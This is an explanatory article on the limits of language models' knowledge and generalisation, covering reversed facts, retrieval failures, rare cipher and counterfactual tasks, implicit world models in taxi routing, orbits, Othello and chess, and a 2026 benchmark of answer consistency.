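A model that gives a fact correctly once may fail to give it when asked in a different way. Paraphrasing a question barely changed the scores of the four models that Golsefid tested, but models have had much more trouble when they must give a fact in the opposite direction from the training text, or carry out an unusual version of a familiar procedure.

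### A fact learned in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often couldn't reverse facts they had learned in one direction.

The researchers made up facts about people who don't exist, so the facts could not have been in any model's pretraining data. One was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and another was that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". For 30 of the facts, the training sentences always gave the name first, and for another 30 they always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers gave GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, extra training on these sentences and then asked about the facts in new words. The table gives the accuracy of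 the largest version of GPT-3.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than producing a name.

The model might still have learned something about the reverse direction without learning enough to answer. To check, the researchers gave it the description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and to a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs. Larger models didn't help, and neither did more training sentences or extra facts that appeared in both orders.

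GPT-3 could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, even though it had not learned "B is A" from training on the same sentence. Given the statement and three solved examples in the prompt, it scored 100% in seven of the eight combinations of model size and direction, and 96.7% in the eighth.

Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. During training, the model reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of" and has to predict the title. The update then makes the model more likely to produce the title after the name. Producing the name from the title would require a different change, which training on this sentence does not encourage because the name comes before the title.

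Two other studies support the idea that the direction of training matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling gaps in a text. On a reversed task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The sentence about Barrington would also appear as "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained in the usual way.

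More training text alone doesn't remove the problem. Golovneva and colleagues point to Zipf's law, by which a few items come up very often and most come up rarely. A rare fact may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked it to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked for her son.

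The 79% is a share of all the parents the researchers asked for, but the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction. GPT-4 therefore failed on about two-thirds of those pairs when asked in the other direction.

Some of these failures may have causes other than the order of the training text. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals, which most of these parents are. But base versions of Llama, which had no such training, also did much better at naming parents than children, so privacy training can't be the whole explanation. Many parents also share their names with other people, so a question like "name a child of David Jones" has no single right answer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which GPT-4's training data gave each fact. The experiment with made-up people has none of these problems, but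 it is less realistic.

People also find some things, such as the alphabet or a poem, harder to recall backwards. Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail as completely as GPT-3 did.

A model's correct answer to a question in the usual order is weak evidence that it can answer the reverse question, especially for facts that few texts mention. The risk of error is much smaller if the user pastes the relevant text into the prompt, because the model then doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

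### Facts that a model has stored but fails to retrieve

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it for that question. Developers typically assume that the knowledge is missing and respond with larger models, more training data or systems that look facts up, according to *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, tried to separate the two causes.

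They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each connecting two things, such as a band and the club where it played its first gig. They asked 13 models about every fact and collected eight answers to each question from each model. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

To test whether a model had *stored* a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. In one version the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a direct question that replaced the last sentence. The fact counted as stored if the model passed either version without writing out its reasoning, since reasoning might let it work out an answer it hadn't stored.

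To test whether the model could *retrieve* the fact, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. For a text that mentions Oasis and then the Boardwalk club, two questions would ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model had to pass all four.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to retrieve 26–34% of them directly. When they could reason in writing first, the failures fell to 11–12%. Written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a reasoning model had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, but at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not stored.

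The definitions of storage and retrieval produce part of the gap between them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one of the two storage questions 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time, and all four retrieval questions 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. These figures are close to the reported ones, even though this hypothetical model has no special difficulty with retrieval. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect of the definitions is smaller than this. Still, the headline figures are not a direct comparison of what models store with what they can retrieve.

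A model might also guess the answer from the passage without having stored it. The researchers tried to select facts that would be hard to guess this way, and the results for small models suggest that they largely succeeded. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, failed the storage test on 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion version failed on 23%. Any fluent model can read the passage, so the answer evidently isn't easy to guess from it, although a large model may be better at guessing.

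### Obscure facts, reverse questions and written reasoning

Comparisons are more convincing when they apply the same standard to both sides. The table gives the percentage of stored facts that two models could retrieve. "Popular" facts come from the fifth of Wikipedia pages with the most views, and "obscure" facts come from the fifth with the fewest. A direct question follows the order of the source text. The figures with reasoning are the figures without it plus the gains that Calderon and colleagues report.

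| Model and type of question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, obscure facts | 63.3 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 83 | 95 |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74 | 93 |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the obscure facts (94.5%) as of the popular ones (99.5%). Without reasoning, however, it failed to retrieve about 37% of the stored obscure facts, compared with about 15% of the popular ones, so a user who had checked it only on well-known subjects would underestimate how often it fails on obscure ones. With reasoning, the rates fell to about 17% and 4%, which is a smaller gap in percentage points, but the model then failed about four times as often on obscure facts as on popular ones.

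Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. A tester who only paraphrases questions about popular facts could therefore see consistently good results and miss both weaknesses in the table.

GPT-5's nine-point gap between direct and reverse questions is far smaller than the gaps from 2023, although the facts and the test were different. When Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions in multiple-choice form, the models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. They take this as evidence that the models have learned the connection in both directions but recall it less reliably in one.

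I̶n̶ multiple-choice form, however, the options include the name that the model has to find.

When "Oasis" is one of the answer choices, a model can recall where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned, and match that to the question. We would therefore expect a good multiple-choice score even from a model that had stored the fact in only one direction.

Written reasoning may help in a similar way. A model could list bands from Manchester and check where each one started, though the study didn't test whether models do this. With reasoning, the models' answers to the same question became more consistently correct, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that reasoning produces more varied answers, so that more of them are correct by luck.

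The strongest models could recall 10–20% of the facts only when they reasoned before answering. A model that has been accurate when reasoning may therefore be less accurate in a faster mode.

### Common and rare ciphers

How well a language model follows a procedure can also depend on how often that procedure appears in its training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "tide" becomes "vkfg", and moving each letter back two places decodes it. With a shift of 13, "tide" becomes "gvqr", and the decoding method is the same except for the number.

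Online forums often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. This shift is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. When told which shift to use and given an example, GPT-4 decoded about half of the sentences with a shift of 13 and 2% of those with a shift of 2. For one sentence, the correct answer was "Well, if they don't come, so be it", but GPT-4 wrote "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

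The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on this and four similar pairs of tasks.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | about 50% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
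| Encode in a play language | Pig Latin, ending in "-ay" | 39% | Made-up version, ending in "-uv" | 13% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no special use.

Some of the rare versions may be harder, and most people would probably also be slower at sorting words in reverse. Difficulty doesn't explain the cipher results as well, because GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, and nobody would expect a shift of 2 to be harder than both. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in texts that explain ciphers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. Sorting numbers is another check, because ascending and descending order are about equally common in text. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

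Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, since 13 is the most common shift in the text the researchers examined, but GPT-4 did better on another shift. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents. They used simple prompts without step-by-step reasoning, and they claim only that rare versions are harder for these models, not that the models can't do them.

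### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Even when the cipher used the familiar shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy depended on what the hidden message said, although the decoding rule is the same for any message. It decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from news articles but only 13% of sentences with improbable words in a scrambled order.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message).

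The first factor on the right is the chance that a message would produce this cipher text, and the second is how likely the message is in general. For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is 1 for the correct message and 0 for every other message, so the second makes no difference. For a model with an imperfect grasp of the cipher, the first factor is above 0 for several messages, so the more common ones have an advantage.

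One test sentence contained the unusual name "Annathon", which GPT-4 decoded as "Annabeth". Suppose the model's grasp of the cipher gives the first factor a value of 0.9 for the right name and 0.1 for the wrong one, but "Annabeth" is 20 times as likely to appear in text. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, and the wrong name wins. (These numbers are invented, and the researchers don't claim that a model literally does this calculation.)

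Such errors are easy to miss because the wrong answer looks more natural than the right one. A model that copies or converts ordinary text correctly still needs separate testing on unusual names, part numbers and other strings that a reader can't correct by eye.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a rule in each of several familiar tasks and told the model about the change. One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so 27 means two nines and seven ones.

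In base 9, 27 + 35 = 63. The ones digits add up to 7 + 5 = 12, which is one nine and three ones, so the ones digit is 3 and the 1 is carried. The nines digit is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 32 = 57, which is six nines and three ones. Someone who forgot the rule and added in base 10 would answer 62.

A model might fail because it ignored the new rule, so the researchers added a simple comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, such as 30 after 28. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent on five of the 11 tasks when it was told to think step by step.

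| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out what a Python program does | Lists start at item 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Draw logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
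| Complete a set in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

The chess result is particularly low given that guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 always correctly identified where the knights and bishops started, but it could barely use that information to judge the moves.

Base 8 and base 9 are equally unfamiliar to most people, who grew up with ten digits, but without step-by-step reasoning GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and only 23.4% in base 9. Programmers use base 8 and base 16, so these appear more often in text than base 9. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap, lowering the base 8 score to 60.2% and raising the base 9 score to 38.6%.

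GPT-4 did much better in base 9 after seeing 16 worked examples, scoring 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. The low scores therefore don't show that it couldn't add in base 9, though a user who only stated the rule would have got a wrong answer most of the time. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they suspect that people would also do worse under changed rules if they were short of time, and would catch up if they had enough.

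Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got all 1,000 base 10 sums right. By the rule of three, that is good evidence that its error rate on such sums is below 0.3%, but its error rate in base 9 was 76.6%.

Models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the changed version too. There were exceptions, such as a task about the positions of objects on a map. GPT-4 scored 98% with the usual compass directions and 9% when the researchers rotated them by 180 degrees. Google's PaLM 2 scored 84% and 91% respectively, so anyone who chose between the two models by their usual scores would have picked the one that did worse on the changed task.

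### What reasoning models changed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the earlier tests on o1-preview. The large gaps between common and rare versions of a task almost disappeared. On acronyms, for example, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, while GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%.

o1-preview was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. It decoded 92% of the most probable shift-cipher messages and 47% of the least probable ones. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the 45-point gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap. The same pattern appeared when o1-preview reversed lists of words, decoded Pig Latin and swapped words in a sentence.

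The model also tended to write more reasoning before improbable answers. For acronyms and ciphers, it used far more tokens on the rare version of the task than on the common one, though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. The rare versions were evidently still harder for it in some way that accuracy didn't measure.

These results come from an early reasoning model, so we can't infer from them how large the effects are in the models of late 2026. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the problem by running a short program to shift the letters, since such a program works equally well on any message. We have less evidence on how newer models handle changed rules, though even Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes lost track of them in the small test of parallel physical worlds.

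A model can also be worse at the rare version of a task even when it scores near 100% on both versions. When o1-preview sorted ordinary lists of words, it did about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order. It did substantially better in alphabetical order when every word began with "i" and it had to compare later letters. Testing whether a model handles a rare version as well as a common one therefore requires examples hard enough that it makes some mistakes.

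## Accurate route directions from an inconsistent map

Reversed facts and rare ciphers test one fact or rule at a time, while a street map tests whether many facts fit together. A driver who knows a city can get around a closed road, but someone who has only memorised the turns for certain trips can't. In this research, a *world model* is a computer model's internal representation of the situation behind its data and of how each move changes that situation. The situation might be a taxi's place in a street network or the discs on a game board. Language models train only on sequences of tokens, so one that predicts the next token well may not have a world model.

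In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues studied the question with taxi rides in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides and worked out routes between them. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination, a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest", and an end marker. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on only these sequences. The street network had 4,580 intersections, and the models never saw a map of it.

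The researchers trained separate models on three sets of routes: 2.9 million shortest routes; 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, with street lengths varied to imitate traffic; and 91 million random walks, which wander before they reach the destination. On new trips, 96–99% of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

### Why a legal turn is weak evidence

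Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, but a model can achieve that with very little information about the current location. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, and play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

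The researchers therefore designed two tests that look several moves ahead. They can be explained with a small grid of two-way streets, with north at the top:

```
A – B – C – D
|   |   |   |
E – F – G – H
```

A taxi can get from A to F by going east and then south, or south and then east. Both routes end at the same corner, so the same moves are legal after each. For example, the taxi can then go east, east and north to reach D. If a model allows that sequence after one route but not the other, it fails the *compression* test.

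The *distinction* test uses two different corners. F and G allow the same next turns (north, east and west), so a single turn doesn't distinguish them. But a taxi can go east twice from F and only once from G. *Recall* is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the model allows from F but not from G. *Precision* is the share of the continuations the model allows from F but not from G that are in fact legal from F and illegal from G.

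In both tests, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. The table shows Vafa and colleagues' results, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

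The compression scores look worse than they are, because the test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one route, and the pair failed if the model ruled out even one of them after the other. If each continuation passes with probability q, independently of the rest, a score of 0.50 means

q^30 = 0.50, which gives q ≈ 0.977.

The model trained on random walks could therefore have got this score by treating as few as 2.3% of continuations inconsistently.

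The low distinction recall of the other two models has another possible explanation. A model trained only on shortest routes would tend to give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it may rule out a continuation for being a detour even if it represents the street correctly.

### What happens after a detour

A detour test avoids that problem, because any legal route to the destination counts as a success. With a set probability at each move, the researchers replaced the model's turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the percentage of valid routes at each detour probability.

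| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of being a detour, the chance of at least one detour in 38 moves is 1 − 0.99^38 ≈ 32%. The accuracy of the model trained on these routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was apparently enough to make it fail on most routes where one occurred.

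The model trained on random walks handled detours far better. When the researchers forced the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, it still completed 93% of routes at a 50% detour rate and 51% at a 75% rate. Its training data included many taxis that strayed from the best route and recovered, whereas the shortest-route data contained only best routes. It also trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route model. But the noisy set was ten times the size of the shortest-route set and gave no better results, so the kind of route probably matters more than the number.

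### A wrong map or a lost position

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route made no sense without it. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. The researchers then put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model had an incoherent map and wasn't just making occasional slips.

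Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this in *World Modeling in Transformers*, after examining the same random-walk model. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then altered these numbers to move the taxi, in effect, to another intersection next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the model gave the right turn from the new location in more than half the trials, so it evidently had a good map and used it to choose turns.

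The errors arose when the model failed to identify the current intersection on that map. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of numbers, and the pattern for the current one can become too weak to stand out. The model may then give a turn that is legal only at some other corner. This happened mostly on long routes when the destination was still far away, a situation that was rare in training. The model will often give several directions in a row that fit the wrong corner, which could produce a tangled map even if its internal map had no false streets. The check with random errors doesn't rule this out, because it didn't include errors of this kind.

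Results from Beckmann and colleagues also show that the compression test largely measured how hard the rest of the trip was. In 146 pairs of routes leading to a shared corner, the model placed the taxi at the correct corner after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Strengthening the signal for the correct position improved the score from 0.524 to 0.691, still far from perfect.

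The two models trained on shortest routes did not have a good map by the same measure. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, so the original conclusion still looks right for those models. The random-walk model's problem resembles that of the language models that had stored a fact but couldn't always retrieve it, and it needs a different remedy, though either problem would get a passenger lost.

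One possible remedy is to train models to also predict their own next internal state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi task for models trained this way. Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller benefit in a small model, which scored 0.556 with this method and 0.523 with ordinary training.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

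Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravitation that also answers questions Kepler's rules don't address. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also arrive at Newton's law. The transformer was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

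The researchers tested what the model had learned beyond prediction by giving it new tasks with only a few examples. They call this test an *inductive bias probe*. Any learner has to fill in the gaps between examples, and its *inductive bias* is its tendency to fill them in one way rather than another.

A simpler task from the same study shows how the test works. A counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and can move left, move right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second square. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random. They then train an already trained model further on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of its final square, and have it label new sequences. If the model relies on the counter's position, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same square. Over many random labellings, it should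 also often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Every move the transformer had predicted in its original task was legal, but it scored 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

For the orbits, the researchers used labels calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine how a system moves. The adapted model often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for similar ones. They then trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

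F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance.

A simple method given the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law from all five samples. This shows the test can be passed, but the method had an easier task than the transformer, which had to infer those quantities from the orbits. The transformer couldn't have inferred a planet's mass that way, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by revealing two of the true forces in each test system. They also trained a model on pairs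 of bodies of similar mass, whose motion reveals both masses, and again got a nonsensical formula.

### Why the orbit model missed the law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The model started training with no information about which bins were close together, so it had to learn this. Liu and colleagues found that it had done so only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't work out the distances needed to calculate gravity.

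They trained new models on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to make the models more robust. When a model was given 100 past positions, its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it was given only two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next, because under Newton's laws it depends only on the current position and the one before. The models that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so choosing models by accuracy alone would have favoured those that encoded the force less well.

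This narrows the 2025 finding without overturning it. Liu and colleagues used a single planet and a fixed sun of constant strength, so the force depended only on the planet's distance from the sun. They also looked for force inside the models, which doesn't show that a model would use it in a new task. But the original failure can't be a general limit on transformers, since fairly simple changes to the setup produced an accurate record of the force.

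The probe may also underestimate what a model has learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive adaptation can corrupt the physics a model has learned, and the force test relied on retraining the model. Vafa and colleagues found that a transformer trained on the board game Othello did no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when they trained both to say which colour had more discs on the board, the Othello model got 95.6% right and the other 75.4%. The Othello model had clearly learned something useful about the board that the probe missed.

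### A usable record of the board in Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. That model's error rate was 0.02%.

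Li and colleagues next looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. At the best layer, the probe misidentified the contents of a square 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe of an untrained model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore altered the internal numbers to represent one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked even for positions that could never occur in a real game.

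Linear probes had failed to find the board, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe can read this ownership easily.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout. Researchers agree less on how the models compute it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, developed a way to find individual neurons that follow rules of the game, and other researchers suspect that the whole computation is a collection of local rules rather than a single general procedure.

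The tests used on the taxi models also support the original Othello result. Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 0.98 on Vafa and colleagues' compression test and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and when the researchers forced random legal moves 10% of the time, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move. As with the Manhattan taxi models, the model trained on purposeful play was much more fragile than the one trained on random play.

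*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tested 24 small transformers at chess against a program that makes only legal moves. Every model made an illegal move in at least some games. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when the program played the moves the model predicted as most likely, in 67% when the program moved at random, and in 97% when the program chose moves likely to provoke an illegal reply.

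A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11% of games against an opponent that moved at random, so training on random games isn't always better. The model may also have had fewer chances to make an illegal move, since a good player usually beats a random one quickly. The internal record of the board mattered less than in Othello. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models this record had no causal role in choosing the next move.

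### How far small models speak for general ones

The taxi models were trained only on routes, though Live Science reported the result as a finding about general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The taxi models had never read a street name or a description of Manhattan, and they couldn't reason in writing or look at a map. We can't infer from their failures how often a general model gives bad directions. Othello-GPT's success also doesn't show that a general model has an accurate record of any other subject.

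Small models are useful because researchers know exactly what data the models were trained on and what the true map or board is. If a model can give legal turns nearly 100% of the time and still fail after one detour, then high accuracy on ordinary cases can't by itself guarantee a consistent map in any model. Researchers have to test directly whether a particular large model has this weakness, either through its answers or by examining its internal circuits.

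Scaling up may not remove the weakness. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five designs of specialised physics models in 25 settings. Larger models and more complex training data improved some results but didn't reliably help in conditions unlike those in training.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled who sat where. In the compression test, it received two different sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, and had to judge whether further statements could be true under each set. It scored only 0.21. Each pair of clue sets had only five further statements, so the calculation used for the taxi routes implies that GPT-4 gave conflicting judgments on at least 27% of them. That minimum is higher than the one implied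 by the taxi score of 0.50, although some of the conflicts may come from ordinary variation between answers.

The orbit study includes a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the missing force values. Most of their predictions were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law when asked. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models first had to recognise that the law applied. Labelling the numbers would have made this a fairer test of whether the models could use the law.

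## Easy questions asked repeatedly and in several versions

The taxi models produced almost flawless routes until a detour forced them off course. Language models can also make mistakes when someone asks the same question again. A tester who asks each question once can estimate the average error rate, but can't tell whether the errors would recur on the same questions or occur on different ones each time.

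Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports how 18 models did on 544 short prompts, more than half of which include an image. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got these wrong, although the best models now solve famous open problems in mathematics.

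The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The exam therefore both repeats questions and alters them, which earlier benchmarks mostly did separately.

### Right at least once and right every time

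Ordinary accuracy on single attempts is *pass@1*. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are. If a model has the same probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its questions, so two models with equal accuracy can have very different scores. For example, two invented models could both be right 75% of the time, but model A has a 75% chance of being right on every question, while model B always gets the same three-quarters of the questions right and the rest wrong.

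| Measure | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt (pass@1) | 75% | 75% |
| At least one of four correct (pass@4) | 99.6% | 75% |
| All four correct (pass^4) | 31.6% | 75% |

Asking model A again will often correct a mistake. Asking model B again never will, but its user can learn which questions to avoid.

*Family pass^4* applies the all-correct rule to a whole family, so the model must answer each of the four prompts correctly four times, for a total of 16 right answers. *Family pass@4* is more lenient. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean at least one right answer in the 16 attempts or at least one for each of the four prompts. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the *Family Reliability Gap*.

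The models answered each prompt six times. The standard way to estimate pass^4 from six attempts is to take all 15 possible groups of four and calculate the share that contain no error. One wrong answer leaves five error-free groups, so the prompt scores 5/15, or one third. Two wrong answers leave one error-free group, and three leave none. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, so a model that gets 23 of 24 answers right scores only one third for that family. The published results fit this method, since the best score, 92.4%, corresponds to 125.7 of the 136 families, and a simple count of families would give a whole number.

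### The scores, and what independent errors would predict

On single attempts, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8%, followed by its GPT-6.2 Sol with 97.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 96.8%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

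A drop from about 97% to 85.8% looks like a sign of erratic behaviour, but a drop of some size follows from the definition. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right

0.97^4 ≈ 88.5%

of the time, and sixteen in a row

0.97^16 ≈ 61%

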